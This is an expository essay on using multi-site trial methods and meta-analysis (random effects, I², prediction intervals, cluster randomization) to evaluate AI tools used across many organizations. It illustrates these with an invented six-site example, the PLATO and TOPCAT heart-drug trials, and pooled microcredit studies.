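# Multi-site trials as a model for evaluating AI deployed in many organizations

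## How results from many sites are combined

A multi-site trial tests one intervention, such as a drug, a teaching method or software, in several organizations. Medical researchers have long run such trials, and economists and psychologists now run them too, because a result from one hospital or school may depend a good deal on conditions there. The methods for combining the results are called meta-analysis. They estimate the average effect and how much the effect really differs between organizations. The size of that difference matters to anyone deciding whether to use the intervention in an organization that hasn't been studied.

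Suppose, using invented numbers, that a regulator has reports on one AI tool from six organizations that process insurance claims. The tool reads case files before they go out and flags mistakes. Without it, about 20% of files contain a mistake. Each organization ran its own randomized comparison. The error rate fell by 8, 6, 5 and 3 percentage points in four organizations, did not change in the fifth, and rose by 4 points in the sixth (a reduction of −4). Each estimate has a standard error of 2 points, which is roughly how far chance alone would typically move it from the truth.

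Each organization here is a site. The effect is the difference the tool makes to an outcome compared with not using it. Heterogeneity means differences in effect between sites beyond what chance produces. The regulator might ask whether the tool helps on average, how much its effect varies between sites, or what effect a seventh organization should expect. The answers to these questions are very different, even though they are all calculated from the same six numbers.

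### The case for borrowing from clinical trials, and the doubts

In *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (2025), Weidinger, Raji and colleagues argue that benchmarks, the fixed test sets on which developers compare models, cannot give assurance about how a system performs across domains and groups of users. They want AI evaluation to learn from drug regulation, aerospace and car safety, where testing starts before release, monitoring continues afterwards, and permanent institutions oversee both. One of their examples is a US database that collects reports of adverse events after vaccination from many places. It helped to reveal heart inflammation following COVID-19 vaccines, which led to a warning and a changed dosage recommendation for males aged 12 to 17.

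That proposal is broad and gives no statistical method for combining results across sites. Two other papers follow clinical trials more closely. *Clinical trials informed framework for real world clinical implementation and deployment* (2025) lays out a four-phase rollout for AI in health care, starting with safety and efficacy. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) collects 33 guidelines, taken largely from medicine, economics, psychology and software engineering, for trials that randomly give or withhold access to AI.

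Fosset, Pensier and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation*, call conventional randomized trials "ill-suited" to clinical AI because a trial often takes several years from design to publication, and by then the developer may have replaced the model. They also say that performance depends so heavily on local patients, data collection and workflow that testing at one site, or even several, will not predict performance across diverse settings. Rosenthal, Beecy and Sabuncu (2025), in *Rethinking clinical trials for medical AI with dynamic deployments of adaptive systems*, argue that recurring local validation, meaning tests with the data and workflow of the site that will use the system, may suit modern AI better than the external validation on which multi-site trials rest.

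Reusing data from earlier trials partly answers the complaint about time. *Data reuse enables cost-efficient randomized trials of medical AI models* (2025) observes that an old and a new model often make the same prediction for the same patient. Where they agree, investigators can reuse outcomes from the earlier trial, and they need new evidence only for the patients on whom the models differ. *Just Trial Once* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion and suggests testing several models in one trial so that the data can be used to evaluate more later updates. This works for a tool that issues a risk score, but it is harder to see it working for a language model, whose free text can vary even when the query is the same.

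The complaint about place differs because it is largely a claim that results vary widely between sites, which a multi-site trial can measure. Fosset and colleagues cite striking but indirect evidence for it. Models that predicted the outcome of antipsychotic treatment well at one hospital did little better than chance at another. This evidence concerns the accuracy of predictions, but the effect of using a tool also depends on what staff do with its output, and they may ignore a good prediction or correct a bad one. Genin and Grote (2021), in *Randomized Controlled Trials in Medical AI*, take what seems the sounder position, that trials are necessary for judging medical AI but insufficient without an account of how the tool changed decisions.

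### What makes six results comparable

An average of the six results is meaningful only if the six organizations tested roughly the same thing. In a drug trial, that thing is a molecule at a given dose, but in an AI trial it also includes the people who use the model. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) argues that a successful trial of AI-assisted diagnosis supports the combination of model, clinicians and workflow that the investigators tested, and does not show that the model would do good on its own.

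In trials, fidelity is how closely a site carries out the intervention as designed. In *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 experts who had run or were running studies of how access to language models changes human performance. They identified nine methodological problems and classed only fidelity as specific to language models. A vendor can update the model, alter a safety filter or change a setting during a study, and the people in the study may never know. If the third of the six organizations received an update in its second month, its 5-point result is an average over two versions of the tool.

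The sites also have to count the same outcome in the same way. Pre-registration means publicly fixing the hypotheses, outcomes and analysis before the results are known. This stops an organization from later choosing a definition of "mistake" that makes its results look better.

How similar trials must be before their results can be combined depends on the question. In *Analysing data and undertaking meta-analyses*, a chapter of the handbook behind Cochrane's reviews of medical evidence, Deeks, Higgins and colleagues (2026) answer the old complaint that meta-analysis mixes apples and oranges by saying that this is fine if the question is about fruit. A regulator asking whether AI checking reduces errors in general could therefore pool trials of several products, but a regulator licensing one product could not. Both would have to consider the chapter's warning that differences between results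 can come from differences in study quality. If the organization that reported 8 points let its graders know which files the tool had checked, part of its lead is bias, and no formula for pooling will separate that part out.

### One true effect, or a distribution of them

The simplest way to pool is the common-effect model, which treats every site as having the same true effect θ. Write yᵢ for the estimate from site i, sᵢ for its standard error and k for the number of sites. Each site then gets a weight equal to one over its squared standard error, so that precise results count for more:

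wᵢ = 1 / sᵢ²

pooled effect = Σwᵢyᵢ / Σwᵢ, with standard error 1 / √Σwᵢ

Statisticians call these inverse-variance weights. In the example, each weight is 1/4 and they sum to 1.5. The pooled effect is 3 points, its standard error is 0.82, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 1.4 to 4.6. On this analysis the tool works, and the regulator could end the evaluation here.

The trouble is the premise. Cochran's Q tests it by adding up the squared distances of the sites from the pooled effect, each multiplied by its weight:

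Q = Σwᵢ(yᵢ − pooled effect)²

The six distances are 5, 3, 2, 0, −3 and −7. Their squares sum to 96, and dividing by 4 gives a Q of 24. If all sites shared one true effect, Q would follow a chi-squared distribution with k − 1 degrees of freedom, here 5, and would average 5. A value of 24 or more would then occur about twice in ten thousand tries, which is strong evidence that the true effect differs between organizations.

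A random-effects model takes that in. In the notation of Veroniki and McKenzie (2024), in *Introduction to new random-effects methods in RevMan*, a training talk on Cochrane's review software, each result has three parts:

yᵢ = μ + uᵢ + εᵢ

Here μ is the average effect across sites, uᵢ is the amount by which site i truly departs from it, and εᵢ is chance error. The uᵢ come from a normal distribution with variance τ², the between-site variance. Its square root τ is in the units of the effect, percentage points in this case. The most familiar estimate of τ² is that of DerSimonian and Laird, who compared Q with the value that chance alone would give it:

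τ² = (Q − (k − 1)) / (Σwᵢ − Σwᵢ² / Σwᵢ), or zero if that is negative

For the six sites, τ² is 19 / 1.25 = 15.2, so τ is 3.9 points. Because the standard errors are all equal, subtracting the variance expected from chance (4) from the variance of the six results (19.2) gives the same τ².

The random-effects weights are 1 / (sᵢ² + τ²). Adding the same τ² to every site's variance makes the weights more equal, so small sites gain influence. In a worked example from Cochrane, on five trials of inpatient rehabilitation, the most precise trial drops from 39% of the total weight to 34%, while the least precise rises from 9% to 11%. In the six-site example the weights were already equal, so the mean stays at 3.

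Veroniki and McKenzie show that DerSimonian and Laird's formula often underestimates heterogeneity when studies are few. In a review of acupuncture for period pain, it put τ² at 1.4, while a newer method, restricted maximum likelihood, gave 2.8. Cochrane's software now uses the newer method by default. The two methods agree on the invented sites, again because the standard errors are equal, but this doesn't make the estimate precise, since six sites give rather little information about how much sites vary. The 95% confidence interval for τ² in the example, calculated by the Q-profile method that Deeks and colleagues describe, runs from 3.5 to about 111, which corresponds to a τ of 1.9 to 10.6 percentage points.

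### Why I² does not measure how much effects vary

Most published meta-analyses summarize heterogeneity with a percentage called I²:

I² = (Q − (k − 1)) / Q

The example gives 19/24, or 79%, which means that 79% of the variation in the six results reflects real differences and the rest is chance. The Cochrane handbook's rough guide classes anything from 75% upward as "considerable heterogeneity", but the percentage doesn't measure how much the effects differ.

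A second set of six sites could have reductions of 3.5, 3.3, 3.2, 3.0, 2.7 and 2.3 points, each with a standard error of 0.2. The mean is again 3, Q is again 24 and I² is again 79%. But τ is now 0.39 points instead of 3.9, and all six organizations gain about the same amount. A regulator who saw only the mean and I² could not tell this reassuring set of reports from the first one.

I² can also change when the organizations differ exactly as much as before, with τ still at 3.9, and only the size of the studies changes. If each organization had checked four times as many files, the standard errors would halve to 1 and I² would rise to about 94%. With a quarter of the files, they would double to 4 and I² would fall to about 49%. *Value and Credibility of Meta-Analysis* therefore advises against calling an I² of 90% "high", since the effects behind it could all be large and beneficial or could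 range from benefit to harm. *Interpreting Heterogeneity Beyond I² in Meta-Analysis* points out that the guide's bands also overlap, so a value of 55% is both "moderate" and "substantial". The developers of I² never meant such bands as rules for deciding whether to pool results.

τ does the job that people want I² to do. *Mistakes Related to Heterogeneity* compares it to the standard deviation of marks in a class. Somebody who knows that the average is 50 and the standard deviation 10 can say that most students scored between 30 and 70. The same reasoning, with some allowance for ignorance, gives a range for the next site.

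### From the average to the next site

Under the random-effects model the standard error of the mean is no longer 0.82 but 1.79, since each site now stands for a scattered population. The usual interval, 1.96 standard errors either side, would run from −0.5 to 6.5. Even that is too narrow with few sites, because it treats τ² as known. The Hartung-Knapp method, which Sidik and Jonkman also proposed, re-estimates the variance of the mean from the observed scatter, using the random-effects weights vᵢ:

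variance of the mean = Σvᵢ(yᵢ − mean)² / ((k − 1) Σvᵢ)

It then replaces 1.96 with the matching value from a t distribution with k − 1 degrees of freedom. For six sites that value is 2.57, and the interval runs from −1.6 to 7.6. Because this interval includes zero, the average benefit that looked secure under the common-effect model is no longer established. Deeks and colleagues warn that the method's interval can be far too wide with two or three studies, and too narrow when the estimate of τ² is zero.

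All these intervals concern the average. A prediction interval gives the range in which the true effect at a new, similar site is expected to lie, and it adds the spread between sites to the uncertainty about the mean:

mean ± t × √(τ² + SE²) = 3 ± 2.57 × √(15.2 + 3.2)

| 95% interval | Percentage points | What it is about |
|---|---|---|
| Common-effect | 1.4 to 4.6 | The one effect that all sites share, if they do share one |
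| Hartung-Knapp | −1.6 to 7.6 | The average effect across sites like these |
| Prediction (t with 5 degrees of freedom) | −8.0 to 14.0 | The true effect at one new site like these |

Some analysts use k − 2 degrees of freedom, as *Effectiveness of current psychological interventions to improve emotion regulation in youth* does. They would report an interval of −8.9 to 14.9, and the difference should not change anyone's decision.

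The prediction interval of −8 to 14 is wide, but the same model can be used to estimate how often the tool would increase errors. If true effects follow a normal distribution with mean 3 and standard deviation 3.9, the effect would be below zero, meaning more errors, at about 22% of new sites. This share is uncertain because τ is estimated imprecisely. With the mean held at 3, the share is about 5% at the low end of the confidence interval for τ and 39% at the high end. The estimate also depends on the assumption of normality, which Deeks and colleagues note is difficult to establish. They encourage prediction intervals when there are about five studies or more, so six is barely enough.

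Adding sites would narrow the interval for the average effect but not the range of effects expected at individual sites. With sixty organizations whose results varied as much as those of the six, the interval for the average would shrink to between 1.9 and 4.1, leaving no doubt about average benefit. The prediction interval would still run from −4.9 to 10.9, because the tool's effect would still differ between organizations. If a regulator approved the tool based on the average, about one site in five would still be worse off.

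Veroniki and McKenzie show the same pattern in real data, using a meta-analysis of programs to coordinate patients' care, an intervention that, like most workplace AI, acts on how an organization runs. Across 17 pooled results, the odds of hospital admission fell by 28%, with a confidence interval for the odds ratio from 0.54 to 0.97, which narrowly excludes 1. The prediction interval ran from 0.30 to 1.73. The programs reduced admissions on average, but one in a new setting could plausibly increase them. Many reviewers would have missed this possibility. *Interpretation of random effects meta-analyses* examined 31 Cochrane reviews that used no random-effects model and found potentially moderate or large heterogeneity in 26.

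A manager at one of the original six organizations wants to know the true effect at that organization. Statisticians estimate it with partial pooling, which moves each site's result part of the way toward the overall mean.

### Files, caseworkers and the design effect

The calculations so far assumed a standard error of 2, but whether that figure is right depends on what each organization randomized. If a coin toss decides whether the tool checks each file, a caseworker who sees the tool's flags on some files may later catch the same mistakes unaided in the comparison files, which are then partly treated too. *AI for Quality Assurance in the Operating Room* (2026) raises this problem for surgeons who take part in both arms of a trial, noting that "AI is not a pill" because most surgical AI acts on how staff deliver care.

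The remedy is cluster randomization: assigning whole sites or units, here all the files of one caseworker, to use or not use the tool. It has a price. Files from one caseworker resemble each other, so each additional file brings less new information than a file from somebody else. With m files per caseworker, the variance of the estimate grows by a factor called the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

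The intracluster correlation ρ is the share of the total variation in outcomes that lies between caseworkers.

Suppose one organization randomized 60 caseworkers with 26 files each, for a total of 1,560 files. With error rates near 20%, treating the files as independent would give a standard error of about 2 percentage points. If ρ is 0.05, the design effect is 1 + 25 × 0.05 = 2.25, so the 1,560 files carry as much information as 693 independent ones, and the correct standard error is about 3 points. Recruiting more caseworkers keeps improving precision, but collecting more files per caseworker helps less and less, because at this ρ one caseworker's files can never carry more information than 20 independent files.

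If all six organizations made this mistake, correcting it also lowers the estimated heterogeneity. With standard errors of 3, Q drops from 24 to 10.7, I² to 53% and τ to 3.2 points, and the estimated share of harmed sites falls from 22% to 17%. The test based on Q now gives a p-value of about 0.06, which many readers would report as "no significant heterogeneity". Deeks and colleagues warn against that reading because the test has little power when studies are few or small. Even with this test result, a τ of 3.2 is a large spread relative to a mean of 3.

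Genin and Grote favor the opposite unit of randomization in medicine. They would randomize each pairing of clinician and patient, so that every clinician serves as their own comparison. The early AI trials they reviewed often enrolled only four to eight clinicians, so randomly assigning clinicians could easily put all the senior ones in the same arm. Randomizing pairings removes differences in skill between the arms but does not reduce contamination. It is probably the better choice for a trial with eight clinicians, but probably not for one with sixty caseworkers.

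Randomizing entire organizations avoids contamination most thoroughly, but researchers then cannot estimate the tool's effect at any individual site, because each site stays in one condition for the whole trial. They can still estimate the average effect, though it is much harder to estimate how much the effect varies between sites (τ). A stepped-wedge trial recovers some of that information by switching sites to the tool one after another in random order and observing each site before and after the switch.

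### Which organizations the six stand for

A prediction interval is a forecast for a site that resembles the sites already studied. *A 7-Step Guideline for Qualitative Synthesis and Meta-Analysis of Observational Studies* states the strict condition that the new study must be a random draw from the same population of studies. This condition will almost never hold for regulators, because organizations volunteer for trials or vendors pick them. The result is site-selection bias if the organizations that take part respond differently from the rest.

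The narrow choice of sites in medical AI trials gives some cause for worry. Of the seven completed trials that Genin and Grote could discuss in 2021, six took place in four hospitals in China. *Beyond the algorithm* cites a later review of 86 randomized trials of AI, most of them at a single center. Another of Genin and Grote's examples shows what a narrow choice of sites can hide. Google Health put an eye-disease detector into eleven clinics in Thailand, where staff often took photographs in poor light, and the system rejected more than a fifth of the images. A trial confined to well-lit academic hospitals could not have found this problem, and its τ would have been small. τ measures the differences among the sites in the data, and widening the interval does not make up for a kind of site that is missing from them. Fosset and colleagues are therefore right about small rural hospitals and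 poorer countries, at least while trials leave them out.

The condition can also fail when the regulator knows why sites differ. A random-effects model treats the reasons for those differences as random, which is sensible while nobody knows them. Suppose the two organizations that saw no gain or got worse results both scan paper files, the other four work from electronic ones, and the seventh scans paper. A forecast centered on 3 points is then wrong for the seventh. But some such explanation can nearly always be found afterwards. In discussing outlying studies, Deeks and colleagues remark that almost any study has at least one feature that sets it apart. An explanation deserves some weight if the regulator wrote it down before seeing the results. Otherwise, it is a hypothesis to test at the next six sites.

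The effect may also change over time. The seventh organization will probably receive a later version of the tool than the first six tested, and its staff may have used AI for longer. The interval from −8 to 14 applies to that organization only if neither difference changes the effect, and the six reports contain no evidence on whether either does.

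## Two heart-drug trials in which regions disagreed

A company that tests a drug in forty countries wants to sell it in all of them, so drug regulators have long had to decide whether results from some sites apply to others. They usually ask the company to run one trial under one protocol and let it plan the trial as if the drug worked equally well everywhere, instead of starting with a random-effects model. Then they check whether the drug's effect differed between regions. In two large trials from the late 2000s, it seemed to. PLATO tested the anti-clotting drug ticagrelor, which did better than the comparison drug overall but seemed to do worse than it in the United States. TOPCAT tested spironolactone for heart failure, and the drug failed overall but seemed to work in the Americas.

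### One protocol, hundreds of hospitals

Regulators in Europe, Japan, the United States and elsewhere share guidelines through the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH). ICH E9 is the general guideline on statistics, which the Japanese drug regulator, PMDA, publishes as *Statistical Principles for Clinical Trials*. ICH E17 covers trials that span countries, and the European Medicines Agency publishes it as *General principles for planning and design of multi-regional clinical trials* (2017).

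Under E9, a central office randomly assigns patients to treatments, preferably using a separate list for each hospital. Both treatment groups then contain similar numbers of patients from every hospital, so a hospital with unusually sick patients affects both groups alike. E17 adds that if outcomes require judgment, the company should consider having one central committee judge them. In practice, doctors who do not know which drug a patient received review the records of each suspected heart attack or stroke using the same definition.

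The usual sample-size calculation assumes, like the common-effect model, that the drug has the same effect at every center. Under E9, the first analysis can therefore let patients' outcomes differ between centers while treating the drug's effect as the same. If the drug works, the investigators should then check whether its effect differs between centers. If the effect varies in size, they should make "vigorous attempts" to find out why and check whether the result holds under different weightings of the centers. If the drug helps at some centers and harms at others for no known reason, regulators may need further trials before they can predict its effect.

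Many trials have too few patients per hospital for such comparisons; PLATO averaged about 22. Investigators therefore compare regions, and E17 lets them pool countries into one region if they specify the pooling in advance and can show that the countries are alike in ways relevant to the drug. Canada and the United States often qualify because their doctors practice similarly. The guideline treats region as a stand-in for other, often unknown, causes of differences, such as disease severity or patients' other medicines. It also defines consistency as the absence of clinically relevant differences between regions, so a test that finds no statistically significant difference is not enough to establish it.

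### PLATO and its American exception

Between October 2006 and July 2008, the PLATO investigators recruited 18,624 patients at 862 centers in 43 countries. All had been hospitalized with an acute coronary syndrome, meaning a heart attack or a sudden loss of blood flow to the heart that could lead to one. Half received ticagrelor and half received clopidogrel, the standard drug, and dummy pills concealed which drug each patient was taking. AstraZeneca, ticagrelor's maker, paid for the trial and coordinated its data.

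*Ticagrelor versus Clopidogrel in Patients with Acute Coronary Syndromes* (Wallentin, Becker and colleagues, 2009) reported that 9.8% of the ticagrelor group died of vascular causes or had a heart attack or stroke within 12 months, compared with 11.7% of the clopidogrel group. The hazard ratio, which compares the rates of these events in the two groups, was 0.84 (95% confidence interval 0.77 to 0.92). Deaths from any cause were also less common with ticagrelor, at 4.5% compared with 5.9%.

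The benefit looked weaker in North America, one of the regions the investigators had specified in advance. They used a test for interaction, which estimates how often chance alone would produce so large a gap between regions if the drug worked equally well in all of them, and got a P value of 0.045. The weaker result came from the United States. According to *The PARTHENON Clinical Development Program*, 11.9% of American patients on ticagrelor had one of the three events, against 9.5% on clopidogrel. An FDA slide that Doshi (2024) reproduced in *Doubts over landmark heart drug trial*, an investigation for the medical journal BMJ, showed a 27% higher risk on ticagrelor. The difference within the United States was not statistically significant (P = 0.15), and in 2009 the investigators had no explanation for it.

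### How little a regional test can detect

Tests for interaction miss most real differences of moderate size, and PLATO's own numbers show why. Statisticians work with the logarithm of the hazard ratio. In a trial with equal groups, its standard error is roughly 2 divided by the square root of the number of patients who had an event. PLATO had 1,878 of them, which gives 0.046 and reproduces the published confidence interval. If a region contributes a share f of the events, then

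SE(region minus the rest) ≈ SE(overall) / √(f(1 − f))

Even when a region holds half the events, comparing it with the rest of the trial is only half as precise as the overall result, and investigators would need four times as many patients to match the overall precision. The published American figures imply about 150 events, or 8% of the total, so the standard error of the American comparison is 0.17, nearly four times that of the overall result.

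If ticagrelor really gave American patients no advantage and the hazard ratio elsewhere was 0.81, roughly what the published figures imply, the interaction test would come out significant only about one time in four. The investigators designed PLATO to have a 90% chance of detecting a 13.5% reduction in risk across the whole trial, and achieving the same chance in each region would have been too expensive. A regulator who took a non-significant test as proof of consistency would usually be reassured whether or not the drug worked in the region.

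Running many tests creates the opposite danger of finding differences that are due to chance. Wallentin and colleagues tested 33 subgroups for both the main outcome and major bleeding. Four of the 66 tests were significant, and chance alone would produce about three.

### Chance or aspirin

Mahaffey and colleagues (2011) examined both possible explanations in *Ticagrelor Compared With Clopidogrel by Geographic Region*. They calculated that, even if ticagrelor worked equally well everywhere, there was a 32% chance that results in at least one of the four prespecified regions would favor clopidogrel. They concluded that chance alone could explain the regional difference.

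That calculation concerns only the direction of a region's result. The size of the American reversal is harder to attribute to chance. If the true hazard ratio were 0.84 everywhere, a country with 150 events would show a ratio above 1 in about one trial in seven, but a ratio of 1.27 or worse in only about one in 170. Anyone who searches 43 countries for strange results can expect to find some, which weakens this evidence. But the FDA would have examined the American result even if it had not been strange.

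The other explanation was aspirin. Nearly all the patients took it alongside the trial drug, and the protocol recommended 75 to 100 mg a day but allowed 325 mg for six months after a patient received a stent. In the United States, 53.6% of patients took a median dose of at least 300 mg, compared with 1.7% elsewhere. Mahaffey and colleagues examined 37 characteristics of the patients and their care, and only aspirin dose explained much of the gap. The hazard ratio was 1.62 (interval 0.99 to 2.64) among Americans on high doses and 0.73 (interval 0.40 to 1.33) among those on 100 mg or less. Patients outside the United States showed a similar pattern, which supports the aspirin explanation because something peculiar to American hospitals would not produce the pattern elsewhere.

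The theory still has a weakness that no reanalysis can fix, because doctors chose the aspirin doses and may have given more to patients who differed in other ways. The two American hazard ratios are also only about two standard errors apart, so the evidence for the theory in the United States, where the result needed explaining, is about as strong as the original evidence of a regional difference. The analysts also found the explanation by searching after they knew the result. Mahaffey and colleagues called aspirin a "possible explanation", which seems right.

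### What the FDA decided

The FDA turned down AstraZeneca's first application. According to Doshi, its outside advisers had voted 7 to 1 for approval in 2010 but wanted the agency to require a further trial in American patients once the drug was on sale. The FDA instead asked for a more detailed analysis of the aspirin theory. Thomas Marciniak, the medical officer who reviewed the new submission, doubted the quality of the trial's data and recommended rejection, writing that "at best, the US results are representative of ticagrelor's efficacy". The agency's leadership overruled him and approved the drug in July 2011. *Multiple Aspirin Dose Analyses Reassured FDA On Brilinta's U.S. Efficacy*, an article in the trade journal Pharmaceutical Approvals Monthly, attributed the reversal to the many analyses that reached the same conclusion about aspirin.

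A senior official reasoned that the FDA should approve ticagrelor whether the American result came from chance or from aspirin. If chance was responsible, the worldwide result applies to Americans too. If aspirin was responsible, American doctors can lower the aspirin dose. An instruction to keep that dose low covers both cases and does little harm if it turns out to be unnecessary. The FDA therefore did not need to know which explanation was true, only that one of them was. Marciniak objected that both might be false, in which case a label about aspirin would do nothing for patients.

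*Variation in Patient Profiles and Outcomes in US and Non-US Subgroups* reports that the FDA used a boxed warning, its most prominent kind, to advise against taking ticagrelor with more than 100 mg of aspirin a day. In March 2024, the agency accepted revisions to the 100 mg language throughout the label because the label already gives the right aspirin dose for each use (FDA, *Supplement Approval*). The boxed warning in the November 2024 label covers only bleeding (FDA, *Highlights of Prescribing Information*). The label still recommends 75 to 100 mg of aspirin and tells doctors to avoid more. For patients who have had a stent or similar procedure, it now suggests considering ticagrelor alone. It still describes ticagrelor as superior to clopidogrel for at least the first year.

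### The dispute over PLATO's data

Critics of the trial have argued that the American data were the reliable part. AstraZeneca's staff monitored most sites, while outside contractors did all the monitoring in four countries: Georgia, Israel, Russia and the United States. Doshi reports that ticagrelor did worse in all four. High aspirin doses can hardly explain the results in the other three, because so few patients outside the United States took them. Chance might explain the pattern, since critics noticed the grouping after seeing the results. A published statistical defense of the trial left out the obvious check, which is to compare all contractor-monitored sites with all company-monitored ones. Its lead author, Kevin Carroll, told the BMJ that such a comparison "makes absolutely no sense". Carroll had been AstraZeneca's chief statistician and was also a co-author of the 2011 aspirin analysis.

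The BMJ also questioned the central review of outcomes. Hospitals had reported heart attacks in 504 ticagrelor patients and 548 clopidogrel patients. After the committee's review, the ticagrelor number was still 504, but the clopidogrel number had risen to 593. Committee members could not agree on the cause of 20 deaths, 17 of them in the clopidogrel group. The 2009 paper also left out 45 deaths that investigators had discovered after patients withdrew their consent.

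These problems are serious, but the added heart attacks alone would not overturn the result. Removing all 45 from clopidogrel's total leaves 969 patients with an event, against 864 on ticagrelor. Ticagrelor's reduction in risk shrinks from 16% to about 11%, which is still roughly two and a half standard errors from zero. If the underlying records are wrong in other ways, as critics allege based on mismatches at individual hospitals, we cannot use this kind of calculation to estimate how much of the reduction would remain.

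The trial's leaders accused their critics of "bad science" and of selecting evidence. The US Justice Department began investigating in 2013 and closed the case in 2014. A department spokesperson later told the BMJ that the allegations "lacked sufficient merit". Wallentin and colleagues took the closure as vindication. The journal that published PLATO did not dispute the missing deaths but doubted that a correction would affect practice. AstraZeneca said it had nothing to add to its 2014 statement. In 2025 BMJ Group published a second investigation, which alleged misreporting in two earlier platelet studies that supported the drug's approval. DocCheck's *Ticagrelor zu gut um wahr zu sein* reports that AstraZeneca told Victor Serebruany, the trial's most persistent critic, that it had examined his concerns about methods and found nothing.

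### TOPCAT's two halves

The US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute funded TOPCAT, which began in August 2006. The trial enrolled 3,445 patients who had symptoms of heart failure but whose hearts still pumped out a normal or nearly normal share of their blood with each beat. About half lived in the United States, Canada, Brazil and Argentina, and the rest in Russia and Georgia. The investigators randomly assigned them to either spironolactone, which is an old and cheap drug, or a placebo.

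After an average of 3.3 years, 18.6% of the spironolactone group had died of cardiovascular causes, survived a cardiac arrest or been admitted to hospital for heart failure, compared with 20.4% of the placebo group. *The non-steroidal mineralocorticoid receptor antagonist finerenone and heart failure*, a review, gives the hazard ratio as 0.89, with a confidence interval from 0.77 to 1.04. Because that interval includes 1, the trial failed by the rules its investigators had set.

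A later analysis split the trial by region. In the Americas, spironolactone cut the risk by a statistically significant 18%, as *Insuficiência Cardíaca com Fração de Ejeção Levemente Reduzida* reports, but in Russia and Georgia it made no difference. Patients in Russia and Georgia also had far fewer deaths and hospital stays, whichever pill they received. *Spironolactone in cardiovascular disease* concludes that most of these patients did not have heart failure.

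The entry rules made that possible. According to *Influence of polypharmacy on patients with heart failure with preserved ejection fraction*, a patient could qualify through either a raised blood level of natriuretic peptide, a hormone that a strained heart releases, or a hospital stay in the past year in which heart failure played a major part. The hormone level is measured in a laboratory and has a fixed cutoff, but the hospital stay depends on whom local doctors admit and what they write in the notes, which can differ between countries even when the protocol is the same.

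Investigators then tested blood from 366 participants for canrenone, a substance the body makes from spironolactone. *Therapeutic approaches in heart failure with preserved ejection fraction* reports that, among patients who were supposed to be taking the drug, those in Russia and Georgia were much more likely to have no detectable canrenone. The test does not show whether the patients skipped their pills or never received them. This is a failure of fidelity, in the previous section's terms, and an AI tool's usage logs could show the same failure when staff never open its warnings.

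Untaken pills cannot fully explain the result, though. They make the spironolactone group look more like the placebo group, but they don't affect the placebo group itself, where the event rate was also very low. They also wouldn't easily hide a real benefit. If a third of patients took none of a drug that cuts risk by 18%, the trial would still show a cut of about 12%. The evidence therefore suggests two separate problems in Russia and Georgia. The trial enrolled the wrong patients there, and some patients didn't take the drug. The low event rate also made the region's result imprecise, because precision depends on the number of events. If one half of a trial has a quarter as many events as the other, its result has twice the standard error.

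### The pooled result or the regional one

A random-effects analysis would combine all these causes into a single between-site variance. A forest plot, the usual chart of results by site, would look the same whether aspirin had weakened the drug's effect or patients had never taken the drug. The right decision depends on the cause, so a regulator needs other kinds of evidence to identify it.

| Possible cause | Evidence that would support it | Reasonable response |
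|---|---|---|
| Chance | Later trials in the region agree with the overall result | Apply the pooled result everywhere |
| A local practice changes the drug's effect | The effect follows the practice within every region | Approve with a condition, such as an aspirin limit |
| Different patients | Untreated patients fare differently, or fail an objective test for the disease | Limit approval to patients with confirmed disease |
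| Undelivered treatment | Blood levels or records of use | Fix delivery and repeat the trial there |
| Faulty data | Hospital records disagree with the trial database | Audit before using any of the results |

E17 mentions a statistical compromise for regions with few patients, shrinkage estimates, also called partial pooling. For the United States in PLATO, the resulting estimate depends almost entirely on how much one assumes regions truly differ. If τ on the log scale is 0.1, which would put most regions within about 20% of the average, the American hazard ratio moves from 1.27 to about 0.94, a small benefit. If τ is 0.3, it moves only to about 1.15, still a harm. Four regions are too few to show which value is closer to the truth, so the regulator still has to ask why the regions differ.

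E17 lists criteria for judging whether a regional difference is real: biological plausibility, the strength of the evidence, and whether the same pattern appears in other outcomes and in other trials. The American result in PLATO meets these criteria fairly well. The differences in deaths, heart attacks and strokes were all in the same direction. In a later trial of mostly Japanese patients, 9.0% of the ticagrelor group had one of the main events, compared with 6.3% of the clopidogrel group, although that trial was too small to be conclusive. Several other studies since 2011 have also found no advantage over clopidogrel. Eric Bates, a co-author of the US treatment guidelines, told the BMJ that better care has left patients with less risk for the drug to reduce. If he is right, PLATO's pooled result may have been correct in 2009 but a poor guide ten years later.

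PLATO's leaders asked regulators to trust the whole trial over one region. Doctors who favor spironolactone ask their colleagues to do the opposite with TOPCAT. Both could be right, but setting aside half of a randomized trial after seeing the results needs strong justification. The canrenone test provides some, because a laboratory can measure whether a patient took the drug without knowing how that patient fared. A patient's country alone is not a justification, since TOPCAT's defenders discount the results from Russia and Georgia, which are among the four countries whose results PLATO's critics trust most.

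The most direct way to find out for ticagrelor was a new American trial that randomly assigned the aspirin dose. The FDA's advisers had asked for a trial in American patients, and under a 2007 law the agency could have approved the drug and required one.

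## Microcredit: separating real differences between sites from chance

Microcredit means lending small sums to poor households, often to start or expand a business. Muhammad Yunus, who championed the idea, won a Nobel Prize for it in 2006. By 2017, outstanding loans worldwide exceeded $102 billion, according to Microeconomic Insights' *Understanding the Average Impact of Microcredit*. Critics blamed the lenders for debt crises in Bolivia and the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh. Between 2011 and 2015, economists published randomized trials from seven countries. None found that access to loans transformed household incomes or did great harm, but the estimates differed, and economists disagreed about whether other countries could rely on them.

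Unlike the hospitals in PLATO and TOPCAT, these seven research teams did not follow a common protocol. They worked with different lenders, who offered different loans to different people.

| Country | Unit randomized | Interest rate per year | Loan size, % of average national income | Length of study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bosnia and Herzegovina | Individuals | 22% | 9% | 14 months |
| Ethiopia | Communities | 12% | 118% | 36 months |
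| India | Communities | 24% | 22% | 40 months |
| Mexico | Communities | 100% | 6% | 16 months |
| Mongolia | Communities | 24% | 36% | 19 months |
| Morocco | Communities | 13.5% | 21% | 24 months |
| Philippines | Individuals | 63% | 24% | 36 months |

Meager (2019) combined the trials in *Understanding the Average Impact of Microcredit Expansions*. The journals that published the trials required the teams to release their household data, so Meager could construct the outcomes the same way for every country. All seven trials measured the profit, spending and revenue of household businesses. Some also measured total consumption, purchases of durable goods, and spending on "temptation" goods. Meager converted all amounts to US dollars of equal purchasing power per two weeks and counted households without a business as earning zero, so that opening one would register as a gain. The effect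 in each trial is the effect of access to loans, whether or not a household borrowed.

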